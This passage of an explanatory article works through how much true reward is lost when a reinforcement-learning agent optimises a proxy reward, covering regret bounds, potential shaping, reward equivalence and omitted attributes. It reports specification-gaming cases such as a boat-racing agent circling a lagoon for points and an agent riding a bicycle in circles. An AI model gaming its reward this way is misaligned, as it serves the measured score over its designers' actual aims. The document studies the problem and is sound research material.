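# How much true reward is lost by optimising a proxy reward

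## What regret under the true reward means

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it a numerical score, the reward, and letting it search for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Designers have to write the reward down or learn it from data, and the result usually differs from what they want. The literature therefore separates the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, from the proxy reward, which the program maximises. A program can maximise the proxy perfectly and still do poorly on the true reward. The formal results concern how much true reward is lost because the program maximised the proxy instead.

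The usual illustration is a boat-racing game. Amodei and Clark trained an agent on the game's points, and it found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, losing every race, as Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues recount in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) reproduces the effect on a smaller scale. The proxy is a cheap sensor's reading, and the true objective is what the agent accomplished. A standard learning algorithm trained on the sensor alone found two separate ways to exploit the difference between the two.

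Specifying the reward more carefully may not make the proxy match the true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly. Learning the reward from people is also difficult because, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes, human feedback can be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context. The two rewards will therefore differ, and the useful question is how much true reward is lost as a result.

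### Markov decision processes

Almost all of this theory models the environment as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function τ, an initial distribution μ over states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent takes an action a in its current state s. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability τ(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward R(s, a, s′). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

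The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its undiscounted value. Discounting keeps the sum finite over an endless run. The expected return J(π) is the average return over all the runs that the policy π might produce, and an optimal policy is one that maximises J.

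In a fixed environment, the reward need not depend on the next state s′. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) replaces R(s, a, s′) with its average over next states under τ. This gives a reward function R(s, a) and leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. From here on, R₀ and J₀ are the true reward and true return, R₁ and J₁ are the proxy reward and proxy return, and S and A are finite.

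Most of what follows uses a small example with one state, which always returns to itself, and three actions. The true reward of the actions is (3, 2, 0) and the proxy reward is (2, 3, 0). This is a decent proxy by most practical standards, since it correctly gives action 3 no reward, though it reverses the order of the other two. A policy consists of the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ of taking each action. Always taking action 1 earns a true return of 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, which is 3/(1−γ). All figures for the example are per step, meaning returns multiplied by 1−γ, which removes the factor 1/(1−γ). Per step, the true return is 3p₁ + 2p₂ and the proxy return is 2p₁ + 3p₂.

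### Return is linear in the occupancy measure

Expected return looks like a complicated function of the policy, because changing the action in one state changes which states come later. A change of variables removes the complication. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, assign to each policy its occupancy measure, the vector of discounted frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state:

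η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the policy is in s and takes a at step t).

Collecting the terms of the return by state and action, instead of by time, then gives

J(π) = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a), summed over all s and a.

The return is the inner product of η, which captures everything about the environment and the policy, and R, which captures everything about value. Two rewards in the same environment are therefore two linear functions on the same set of vectors. Most results on proxy rewards use this fact.

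Which vectors are occupancy measures? The entries cannot be negative, and they have to respect the flow of the environment: the total frequency of a state equals its initial probability plus γ times whatever flows into it from other states and from itself. In symbols,

Σₐ η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ η(s, a) τ(s′ | s, a), with the last sum over all s and a.

Adding these equations over all s′ shows that the entries of η sum to 1/(1−γ), which we will use in the ε bound below. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) gives similar constraints for problems with a fixed number of steps, where the starting state has total mass 1. It also shows how to recover a policy from a vector by dividing the frequency of each action in a state by the total frequency of that state. This division is undefined in states the policy never reaches, but *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms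 for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) points out that any action will do there because the choice doesn't affect the occupancy measure.

The policies' points form a bounded set defined by finitely many linear constraints, so the set is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that its corners are the points of the deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state. If a deterministic policy's point lay strictly between two others, the policies behind those two points would have to take the same actions as it does wherever it goes, so all three points would be the same. Every corner is also the unique best point for some reward, and every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so every corner belongs to a deterministic policy. Karwowski and colleagues give the polytope's dimension as |S|(|A|−1).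 For the running example that is 2, and the polytope is a triangle with one action at each corner.

Finding an optimal policy therefore means solving a linear program, which maximises a linear function over a polytope, and some corner of the polytope always achieves the maximum. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* shows that, for a fixed number of steps, a policy's return is within ε of the best possible exactly when its occupancy measure achieves a value within ε of the linear program's maximum.

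The point halfway between two corners corresponds to tossing a coin once at the start and following the chosen policy throughout, which is not in general the same as averaging the two policies' action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hallway. An agent that chooses left or right once and sticks to it reaches an end, while one that chooses again at every step moves back and forth around the middle. In the one-state example, both kinds of mixing give the same occupancy measure, which is part of the reason for using it.

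### Regret of the optimum, regret of a move

Write π₀* for a policy that maximises the true return and π₁* for one that maximises the proxy return. The regret of the proxy-optimal policy is

J₀(π₀*) − J₀(π₁*).

If several policies tie for the best proxy return, the cautious choice is to calculate regret using the one with the lowest true return. In the example, π₀* always takes action 1 and π₁* always takes action 2, so the regret is 3 − 2 = 1 per step. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) states its guarantees in terms of regret.

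It presupposes that training reaches the proxy optimum, and training often doesn't. Skalse, Howe and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path of optimisation. A training run yields a sequence of policies that tends towards higher proxy return, and it may stop anywhere. It may also start anywhere, including at a policy that was already good by the true reward. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a paper on distances between rewards, accordingly look at every move from a policy π to a policy π′ that does not lower the proxy return, and ask how much true return such a move can destroy. The worst-case regret is

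the maximum of J₀(π) − J₀(π′) over all pairs with J₁(π′) ≥ J₁(π).

The move from π₀* to π₁* is one of these pairs, so worst-case regret is never smaller than the regret of the proxy-optimal policy. In the example it is strictly larger. Start from action 1, with true return 3 and proxy return 2. Move to a mixture that takes action 2 with probability 2/3 and action 3 with probability 1/3. The proxy return is still 2, and the true return has dropped to 4/3. The loss is 5/3. (For a strict improvement in the proxy, shift a sliver of probability from action 3 to action 2, and the loss stays as close to 5/3 as one likes.)

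If a move is permitted only when it does not lower the proxy return, no permitted move can lower the true return by more than 5/3. For any policy with probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃, the true return 3q₁ + 2q₂ is at least two thirds of the proxy return 2q₁ + 3q₂. A permitted move from p therefore leaves a true return of at least (4/3)p₁ + 2p₂, so the loss is at most (5/3)p₁, which is largest when p₁ = 1. The loss can exceed 1 only because the agent can randomise. If it had to stick to one action, the worst permitted move would be from action 1 to action 2, which lowers the true return by 1.

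Worst-case regret is itself the answer to a linear program, this time over pairs of occupancy measures: both the loss and the condition on the proxy return are linear. Anyone who knows both rewards and the environment can compute it. In practice nobody knows the true reward well enough, hence the interest in bounds. (The name also has a second use. Everitt and colleagues write "worst-case regret" for the largest regret over a class of environments that an agent might be facing, which is a different maximum.)

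Neither figure means much on its own, because multiplying the true reward by ten multiplies both by ten. The usual solution is to divide each by the range of the true return over all policies, max J₀ − min J₀. In the example this range is 3, so the normalised regret of the proxy-optimal policy is 1/3 and the normalised worst-case regret is 5/9.

Dividing by the overall size of the reward instead would be a mistake, as Skalse and colleagues argue at some length in *STARC*. Add 1,000 to every true reward in the example, giving (1003, 1002, 1000). The proxy-optimal policy now loses only about 0.1% of the best return, but no policy can affect the 1,000. It still loses a third of the part that the choice of policy does affect. Dividing by the range does discard the absolute size of the loss, and losing a third of a trivial range may matter less than losing a hundredth of a huge one. The ratio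 is also undefined when every policy has the same true return, but regret is then zero anyway.

### What a proof of optimality establishes

Optimality is sometimes provable, and the proof can be short. Suppose a function V assigns a number to each state such that, for every state and action,

V(s) ≥ R₁(s, a) + γ · (the average of V over the next states).

Then no policy can earn a proxy return above the average of V over the initial states, and a policy that earns exactly that much is optimal. In the example, V = 3/(1−γ) passes the test for all three actions, and always taking action 2 earns exactly 3/(1−γ), so no policy has a higher proxy return.

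That argument does not use R₀, so the same proof holds whether the true reward is (2, 3, 0), (3, 2, 0) or (3, 0, 2). The policy loses nothing in the first case, a third of the range in the second, and all of it in the third. Gleave and colleagues object that training a policy on a learned reward and watching how it behaves does not show whether disappointing behaviour comes from a bad reward or from failed optimisation. A proof of optimality rules out failed optimisation, so the fault must lie in the reward or in a wrong model of the environment.

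A cleverer policy can do little to hedge against a bad proxy unless some assumption ties the proxy to the true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for the case without such an assumption, where the true reward can be any function of the state with values between 0 and 1, and the observed reward can be any distortion of it. Under their definition of regret, every policy, including one that learns from what it observes, has a worst-case regret over all these environments of at least half the largest possible.

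The proof pairs each true reward r with a reversed one, 1 − r, and a distortion that produces exactly the same observations. The agent therefore behaves identically in both cases, and any reward it gains in one case it misses in the other. Its regrets in the two cases add up to the full range, so at least one of them is half the range or more. In the running example, the reverse of (3, 2, 0) is (0, 1, 3). Always taking action 2 loses 1 under the original reward and 2 under the reversed one, and any other policy's two losses also sum to 3. The policy that minimises the larger loss therefore loses 3/2 under each reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar result for proportional regret. When the set of possible true rewards is rich enough, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value under some reward in the set. The paper's example has two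 states and two candidate rewards, one for time spent in each state. The best available policy alternates between the states and loses half of the attainable value.

Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, because if every distortion is allowed, the reward the agent observes need have no connection to the true reward. The theorem is useful because it shows that guarantees have to come from assumptions about how the two are related. The cleaning gridworld has the strongest kind of assumption, an exact identity relating proxy reward, true reward and a cost signal. This identity gives a firm lower bound on true performance when training enforces the cost as a hard constraint. But writing such an identity requires full knowledge of the true reward, and for most proxies much less is known.

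### If the rewards differ by at most ε

The simplest premise is that the proxy is nearly right everywhere. Suppose that R₀ and R₁ differ by at most ε on every transition. Then the proxy-optimal policy loses at most 2ε/(1−γ):

J₀(π₀*) − J₀(π₁*) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ).

For the proof, take any one policy and compare its two returns. The difference J₀(π) − J₁(π) is the inner product of the occupancy measure with R₀ − R₁. The entries of the occupancy measure are non-negative and sum to 1/(1−γ), and no entry of R₀ − R₁ exceeds ε in size, so the two returns differ by at most ε/(1−γ). Now split the regret into three brackets:

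[J₀(π₀*) − J₁(π₀*)] + [J₁(π₀*) − J₁(π₁*)] + [J₁(π₁*) − J₀(π₁*)].

Each outer bracket compares one policy under two rewards, so it is at most ε/(1−γ). The middle bracket is zero or negative because π₁* has the best proxy return, and this is the only step that uses optimality.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses this splitting argument. Comparing one policy under two rewards is the reward half of the simulation lemma, a standard result on planning with an inaccurate model. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) restates the lemma with the same ε/(1−γ) term. Lobel and Parr tighten the lemma's bound for models with inaccurate transitions. When the transitions agree, their bound reduces to ε/(1−γ), and they prove it tight, so the bound for the reward half cannot be improved.

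The proof does not rely on π₀* being the best policy, so the three brackets obey the same limits for any π and π′ with J₁(π′) ≥ J₁(π). The bound therefore covers worst-case regret as well. In the running example, the rewards differ by 1 on actions 1 and 2 and by 0 on action 3, so ε = 1 and the bound is 2 per step, or 2/3 of the range. The actual losses are 1 for the proxy-optimal policy and 5/3 for the worst move, so the bound is reasonably tight for such a crude argument. The factor of 2 cannot be reduced in general. With two actions, true reward (2, 0) and proxy reward (1, 1), ε is 1 and a policy that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 2.

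The bound seldom helps in applications, mostly because its premise is false. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the observed reward stays within ε of the true reward, but dropped the assumption because all of their motivating examples violate it. In the boat race, the lagoon gives a high observed reward and a true reward of zero. Since ε is the maximum error over all transitions, one such region anywhere in the environment is enough to make ε large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1−γ), so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches one half.

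Nobody can observe ε, because it is a maximum over all transitions; people can only measure an average over a sample. Gleave and colleagues prove a corresponding bound on regret of 2K/(1−γ) times the average difference between the rewards. Here K measures how badly the sample under-represents the transitions that the two optimal policies make. It must be large enough that K times a transition's sampling probability is at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given step. If the three actions in the example are sampled equally, the average difference is 2/3 and K is 3, which gives a bound of 4 per step. This bound is useless because the whole range is 3. For uniform sampling, K can be as large as |S|²|A|.

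*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* instead defines misalignment as the expected gap between the two rewards on the states and actions that the optimised policy visits. This measure catches actions that the proxy overrates but misses those it underrates. For example, if the true reward is (3, 2, 0) as before and the proxy is (1, 2, 0), the proxy-optimal policy always takes action 2. The two rewards agree on that action, but the policy still loses 1 unit of true reward per step because the proxy underrates action 1. As the three brackets show, the proof also needs the proxy to be accurate along π₀*, where the trained agent may never go.

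The same error per transition can cause more regret over a longer horizon. Suppose a task pays 1 once, only on reaching a goal, so that the range of the true return is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per transition gives a bound of 2, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. But errors of this size can still cause a total loss. If the proxy mistakenly pays 0.01 for every step spent idling, idling forever is worth as much under the proxy as reaching the goal at once, so a policy that is optimal for the proxy can earn no true reward.

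The bound depends on ε, the largest difference between the two rewards, which doesn't measure how differently they rank policies. *STARC* gives two examples. A reward and a large multiple of it can be far apart in value but rank all policies identically, while a tiny reward and its negative are very close but rank all policies in opposite orders. With the true reward (3, 2, 0) and the proxy (300, 200, 0), ε is 297 and the bound is 594, yet the loss is zero. With (0.03, 0.02, 0) and (−0.03, −0.02, 0), ε is only 0.06, but the proxy-optimal policy takes action 3 and loses everything there was to gain. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state, can also make ε arbitrarily large without changing the ranking of any two policies.

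## Which differences between rewards do not matter

If the proxy and the true reward rank all policies in the same order, changing policy to raise the proxy return cannot lower the true return, however different the two rewards look. It makes sense to check for this before estimating how much true reward is lost by optimising the proxy.

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to compare them, as the scaled and negated rewards at the end of the previous section showed. Return is the inner product of a reward with an occupancy measure, so the ranking of policies depends on the reward's direction and not on its length. The occupancy measures fill a polytope of |S|(|A|−1) dimensions inside a space of |S||A| dimensions. The component of a reward perpendicular to that polytope adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it does not affect the ranking either. In the running example,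 the polytope is a triangle in three-dimensional space and the perpendicular direction is (1, 1, 1), which is why adding 1,000 to all three rewards did not change which policy is better.

### Potential shaping

Designers often add bonuses to a reward to speed up learning, for instance for getting closer to a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that never changes the optimal policy. Choose a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … the bonuses contribute

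[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second against the third, and so on. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first of these terms shrinks to zero as the run continues. Averaging over runs gives

J′(π) = J(π) − (the average of Φ over the initial states).

Shaping a reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount, because the shift depends only on where a run starts, which no policy can influence. The full ordering of policies and the differences between their returns therefore stay the same, so shaping the true reward does not change any policy's regret.

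An environment has two states, left and right, with potentials 0 and 10, and γ = 0.9. Moving from left to right adds 9 to the reward, each further step on the right adds −1, and moving back adds −10. An agent that starts on the left, moves right and stays there collects discounted bonuses of 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0. If it moves back and forth, it collects 9 − 9 + 7.29 − 7.29 + … = 0.

Other bonuses can give endless reward. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives an undiscounted example in which each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1 each time, and doing so forever earns more than reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step back turns the bonus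 into a difference of potentials, and the loop earns −2, as it did originally. The slides also quote Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal without punishing it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The cancellation works only if the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes. If runs can end, this term depends on where and when they end, so *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) requires the potential to be zero in terminal states. Adding a constant bonus c to every reward is harmless in an endless task, because it is potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1−γ) everywhere. If the task can end, this potential breaks the requirement, and the bonus rewards the agent for keeping the run going.

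### Scaling and redistribution

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by that constant. Compare action 2 in the running example with an even mixture of actions 1 and 3:

- Under (3, 2, 0), action 2 earns 2 and the mixture earns 1.5.
- Under (300, 200, 0), action 2 earns 200 and the mixture earns 150.

Applying an increasing function to the reward keeps the actions in order, but it can change the ranking of policies that mix them. For example, squaring the rewards gives (9, 4, 0), so the mixture earns 4.5 and beats action 2, which earns 4. The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order, because a policy can have some chance of a good outcome and some chance of a bad one.

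The third harmless change, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability:

- One reward pays 2 in either case, an average of 2.
- Another pays 5 for the first state and −1 for the second, also an average of 2.

Individual runs can score very differently under these two rewards, but every policy has the same expected return under both. S′-redistribution also allows any change to the reward on transitions that have probability zero. Two rewards differ by S′-redistribution exactly when averaging them over next states, as in the earlier reduction to R(s, a), gives the same result.

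### Nothing else preserves the ordering

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that this list is complete in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, all of them reachable, two rewards give the same policy ordering if and only if they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution, in any combination. Skalse and colleagues restate this as Proposition 1 of *STARC*, which defines distances between rewards that ignore exactly these differences.

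The calculations above show that the three changes are harmless, and a short argument makes the converse plausible. Suppose two rewards R₀ and R₁ order policies the same way, and take a best and a worst policy under R₀. Let π be another policy whose return under R₀ is, say, two thirds of the way from the worst to the best. Then π ties under R₀ with a policy that chooses at random at the start, following the best policy with probability 2/3 and the worst with probability 1/3. (An ordinary policy with the same occupancy measure exists because the polytope is convex.) The two must also tie under R₁, so π is two thirds of the way up under R₁ as well. The same argument applies to every other policy, so J₁ = cJ₀ + b for some constants c > 0 and b.

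The difference R₁ − cR₀ then gives every policy the same return. After averaging over next states, the rewards with this property form a space of |S||A| − |S|(|A|−1) = |S| dimensions. Potential functions have |S| free values, and different potentials produce different bonuses when γ < 1, so potential shaping accounts for the entire space and there is no fourth kind of change.

The running example has only one state, so shaping can only add a constant. A proxy therefore passes the check only if it has the form c·(3, 2, 0) + b with c positive. For example, (1006, 1004, 1000) passes with c = 2 and b = 1000, but (2, 3, 0) fails because matching its first two entries would require c = −1.

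A proxy that passes has a worst-case regret of zero. The converse holds unless every policy has the same true return, in which case every proxy has zero regret.

### Agreeing on the optimum is weaker

Two rewards can share their optimal policies and disagree about all the others. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe exactly when the optimal policies coincide. There must be a function ψ of the state such that

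ψ(s) ≥ R₁(s, a) + γ · (the average of ψ over the next states),

with equality for precisely those actions that are optimal under R₀. This is the inequality that certified optimality in the previous section, with a condition on when it is tight. It leaves a great deal of freedom, because the rewards of suboptimal actions can fall as far below the limit as one likes. For the true reward (3, 2, 0), any proxy with its largest entry in first place will do.

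The following table gives the two normalised regrets for four proxies, all measured against the true reward (3, 2, 0).

| Proxy reward | Regret of the proxy-optimal policy | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| (1006, 1004, 1000) | 0 | 0 |
| (9, 4, 0) | 0 | 2/9 |
| (2, 3, 0) | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| (3, 0, 2) | 0 | 8/9 |

An agent that reaches the optimum of the proxy in the last row, (3, 0, 2), loses no true return. But this proxy permits a worse change of policy than the proxy with the wrong optimum does. A policy that takes action 1 with probability 2/3 and action 2 with probability 1/3 has a proxy return of 2 and a true return of 8/3. Switching to always taking action 3 keeps the proxy return at 2 but reduces the true return to zero.

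Which kind of agreement a designer needs therefore depends on how close training gets to an optimum. Skalse and colleagues point out in the invariance paper that reinforcement learning often fails to find a global optimum, so preserving the whole ordering is the prudent choice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two kinds of agreement differ in every environment except those with one state and two actions.

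The distinction also affects what a designer can learn about the true reward by watching someone act on it, which is the aim of inverse reinforcement learning. A demonstrator who always acts optimally reveals little beyond which actions are best, so one who makes mistakes can reveal more. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action falls exponentially with the long-run return it sacrifices, so the frequency of each mistake shows how much return it loses. Unlimited data from such a demonstrator determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which is enough to recover the full policy ordering. This result depends on people making mistakes at exactly the rates the model assumes.

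### When the environment changes

Both kinds of agreement described so far hold in one environment, and changing what the agent can reach may end them. Gleave and colleagues give a simple example with three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns a reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so watching it would reveal no problem. If A is no longer reachable at deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state. The same thing happens in the running example when the proxy is (3, 0, 2) and action 1 is removed. The agent takes action 3 and loses all the true reward that was still available.

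The second example changes only how reliably the agent moves. Two rewards on a three-by-three grid, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy when the agent always moves where it intends to, which is to walk along the middle row. Testing only in this deterministic grid would therefore suggest that the two rewards are interchangeable. But under Cliff, slipping off the middle row can incur a penalty of 4. Once there is a significant risk of slipping, the optimal policy for Cliff is to take the top row instead, which incurs a penalty of 1 but keeps the agent away from the edge.

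A designer who does not know the deployment environment may want a third and stronger kind of agreement, in which the optimal policies coincide under any dynamics. Potential shaping and positive scaling both guarantee this as long as γ stays the same, because neither calculation above used the transition probabilities. S′-redistribution does use them, so it does not guarantee this. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other way of modifying a reward can lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the environment.

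That converse concerns modifications that must be safe for every reward. A particular pair of rewards can agree in every environment even if shaping and scaling cannot turn one into the other. Skalse and Abate give an example in which one reward is 1 if a certain action leaves the agent in its current state, 0.5 if that action leads to a second state, and zero otherwise. The other reward swaps the 1 and the 0.5. Whatever the transition probabilities, the two rewards' averages for that action are either both positive or both zero, and their averages for all other actions are zero. The rewards therefore differ only by a positive factor in any given environment, though the factor varies between environments.

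A slight change in the dynamics can greatly change a proxy's average reward. Take again an action that leads to one of two states with equal probability, and for which the true reward is always 2. A proxy that gives 1,002 for the first state and −998 for the second also averages 2, so it passes the check. If the probabilities at deployment are 0.51 and 0.49, the proxy's average becomes 22, or −18 if the two values are swapped, while the true average stays at 2. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove more generally that if the transition probabilities for a state and action change at all, a proxy that was equivalent to the true reward in training can have any average reward for that state and action at deployment.

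Realistic proxies rarely contain rewards this extreme on purpose, but behaviour in the training environment cannot rule them out. Skalse and Abate show in the 2024 paper that, once the transition probabilities change in even one place after training, two rewards can fit the training behaviour equally well and still rank policies in opposite or nearly opposite orders.

Shaping depends on the discount factor γ, just as redistribution depends on the transition function τ. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states this explicitly, while *STARC*'s proposition leaves it implicit. In the earlier example of two states with potentials 0 and 10, suppose the designer computed the bonuses for γ = 0.9 but trains the agent with γ = 0.99. Moving right and staying there now collects 9 − 99 = −90 in bonuses instead of 0, so the agent will stay on the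 left unless the true reward of being on the right is worth more than 90. Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment where actions influence what happens next, no guarantee holds after a change of discount factor, however small. They find this surprising, since people usually choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and it can be hard to establish afterwards which value produced a given policy.

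## What happens to attributes the proxy leaves out

Few proxies are equivalent to the true reward, often because they leave out something the designers care about. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them, will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be very bad. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

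Economists had already studied this problem in employment contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) recounts Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 argument that it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by their students' test scores. Creative problem-solving is hard to measure, so paying by test scores would lead teachers to spend more time on test preparation and less on teaching it. The paper draws the same lesson for a program that drives a car. Designers can easily reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but they would struggle to reward it for making room for other drivers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) also applies Holmström and Milgrom's theory to AI, where the performance metric's structure is unusually transparent.

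This leaves open when an omission does harm, and how much. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a model that gives precise answers to both questions, but the answers depend on assumptions that need some checking.

### The model

The state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, and each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. The true utility function U gives the value of each state to people. A state s is possible only if it satisfies the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. Both U and C are continuous and increase whenever one attribute increases and the others stay the same. When C(s) = 0, one attribute can therefore increase only if another decreases.

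The designer gives the agent a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is a number less than L, not a return. The agent then changes the state gradually, staying within the budget, and its proxy utility approaches the highest feasible value or grows without limit. There are no other assumptions about the path.

The running example fits this model if the attributes are p₁ and p₂, the probabilities of actions 1 and 2. The true return per step, 3p₁ + 2p₂, increases in both. The budget is p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1, and any remaining probability goes to action 3, which earns no true reward. Both lower bounds are 0.

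### Omitted attributes fall to their lower bounds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 applies to any proxy utility that is continuous and increasing in the attributes it mentions. If the state converges to some s*, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in s*.

For the proof, suppose that some omitted attribute is still above its lower bound in s*. Lowering it slightly doesn't change the proxy utility, which does not depend on it, but reduces C and so frees some of the budget. Since C is continuous, the agent can then increase the proxy utility by raising a mentioned attribute slightly without exceeding the budget. So s* did not have the highest feasible proxy utility, and the agent would not have settled there.

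In the running example, the proxy (0, 1, 0) rewards only action 2. Optimising it drives p₁ to zero and leaves a true return of 2, so the regret is 1, or a third of the range. The proxy (1, 0, 0) rewards only action 1 and drives p₂ to zero, but this loses no true return, because p₂ is also zero at the true optimum. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't show that optimising an incomplete proxy is harmful, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. It also describes only the end of the process, not how fast the omitted attributes fall.

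The proof never uses U, so the theorem also covers proxies that merely correlate with what people want, as Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosopher's reply to the model. Suppose people care only about x, and the designer rewards y because x and y usually rise together. If both draw on the same budget, maximising y will drive x to its lower bound, however strong the correlation was before optimisation.

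### When the loss has no limit

Neth gives an example that shows how large the loss can become. The attributes are happiness x and beauty y, the true utility is x + y, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Utility is highest, at about 6.64, when x = y ≈ 3.32. If the proxy is x alone, then by Theorem 1 y falls to its lower bound, which is 0 in Neth's version. The other two rows of the table show the results when the bound is lower.

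| Lower bound of y | Final x | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Moving the bound from 0 to −100 lets the agent raise x by only 0.07, and it gives up 100 units of y to do so.

Theorem 2 gives a condition on U and C, ignoring the lower bounds, for when this can happen. The condition is that for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. If you push the world far enough in any direction, it then becomes either impossible or worse than u. The condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete proxy of the kind in Theorem 1 and every omitted attribute, there is a threshold such that, if the attribute's lower bound is below it, optimising the proxy brings the true utility down to u or less in the limit.

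The proof of the harmful direction is short. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy utility among the feasible states with true utility of at least u. If the omitted attribute is above its lower bound in that state, the agent can lower it and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. The resulting proxy utility is higher than that of any feasible state with true utility of at least u. Once the agent's proxy utility exceeds that maximum, the true utility must be below u.

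The loss in the theorem is unbounded only in the sense that utility can fall below any given level if the attributes' lower bounds are low enough. In any one problem with finite lower bounds, utility can't fall below the value it has when every attribute is at its bound.

Checking compactness directly is awkward, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a sufficient condition in terms of sensitivity. The sensitivity of attribute i is

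(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility gained per unit of budget when the agent spends a little more on that attribute. Compactness holds if three things are true:

- Each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and it tends to zero.
- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- ∂C/∂sᵢ never drops below some fixed positive number, for any attribute.

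The first of these covers both diminishing returns and increases that use up more and more of the budget. An agent that keeps raising a mentioned attribute eventually gains almost no true reward from the extra budget it uses, and it takes that budget from omitted attributes, where it added more. The third ensures that an omitted attribute keeps releasing budget at a minimum rate as it falls, so the losses add up without limit. The third isn't strictly necessary, because in Neth's example the loss is unbounded even though lowering y frees almost no budget once y is very negative.

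In the running example the sensitivities are 3 and 2 everywhere, so they do not tend to zero. Compactness fails too. Without lower bounds, the agent could keep exchanging action 2 for action 1 and gain 1 unit of true return each time.

### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of these four attributes. To represent the limits on screen space and users' attention, the paper requires the squares of the attributes to sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers' proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

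All four attributes need a lower bound of 0 here, because lowering a negative attribute would increase its square and use up budget instead of freeing it. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with high diversity and well-being, as it might under a chronological ranking. The agent then raises revenue and engagement equally, lets the other two fall equally, and always uses the whole budget.

| State | Proxy utility | True utility |
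|---|---|---|
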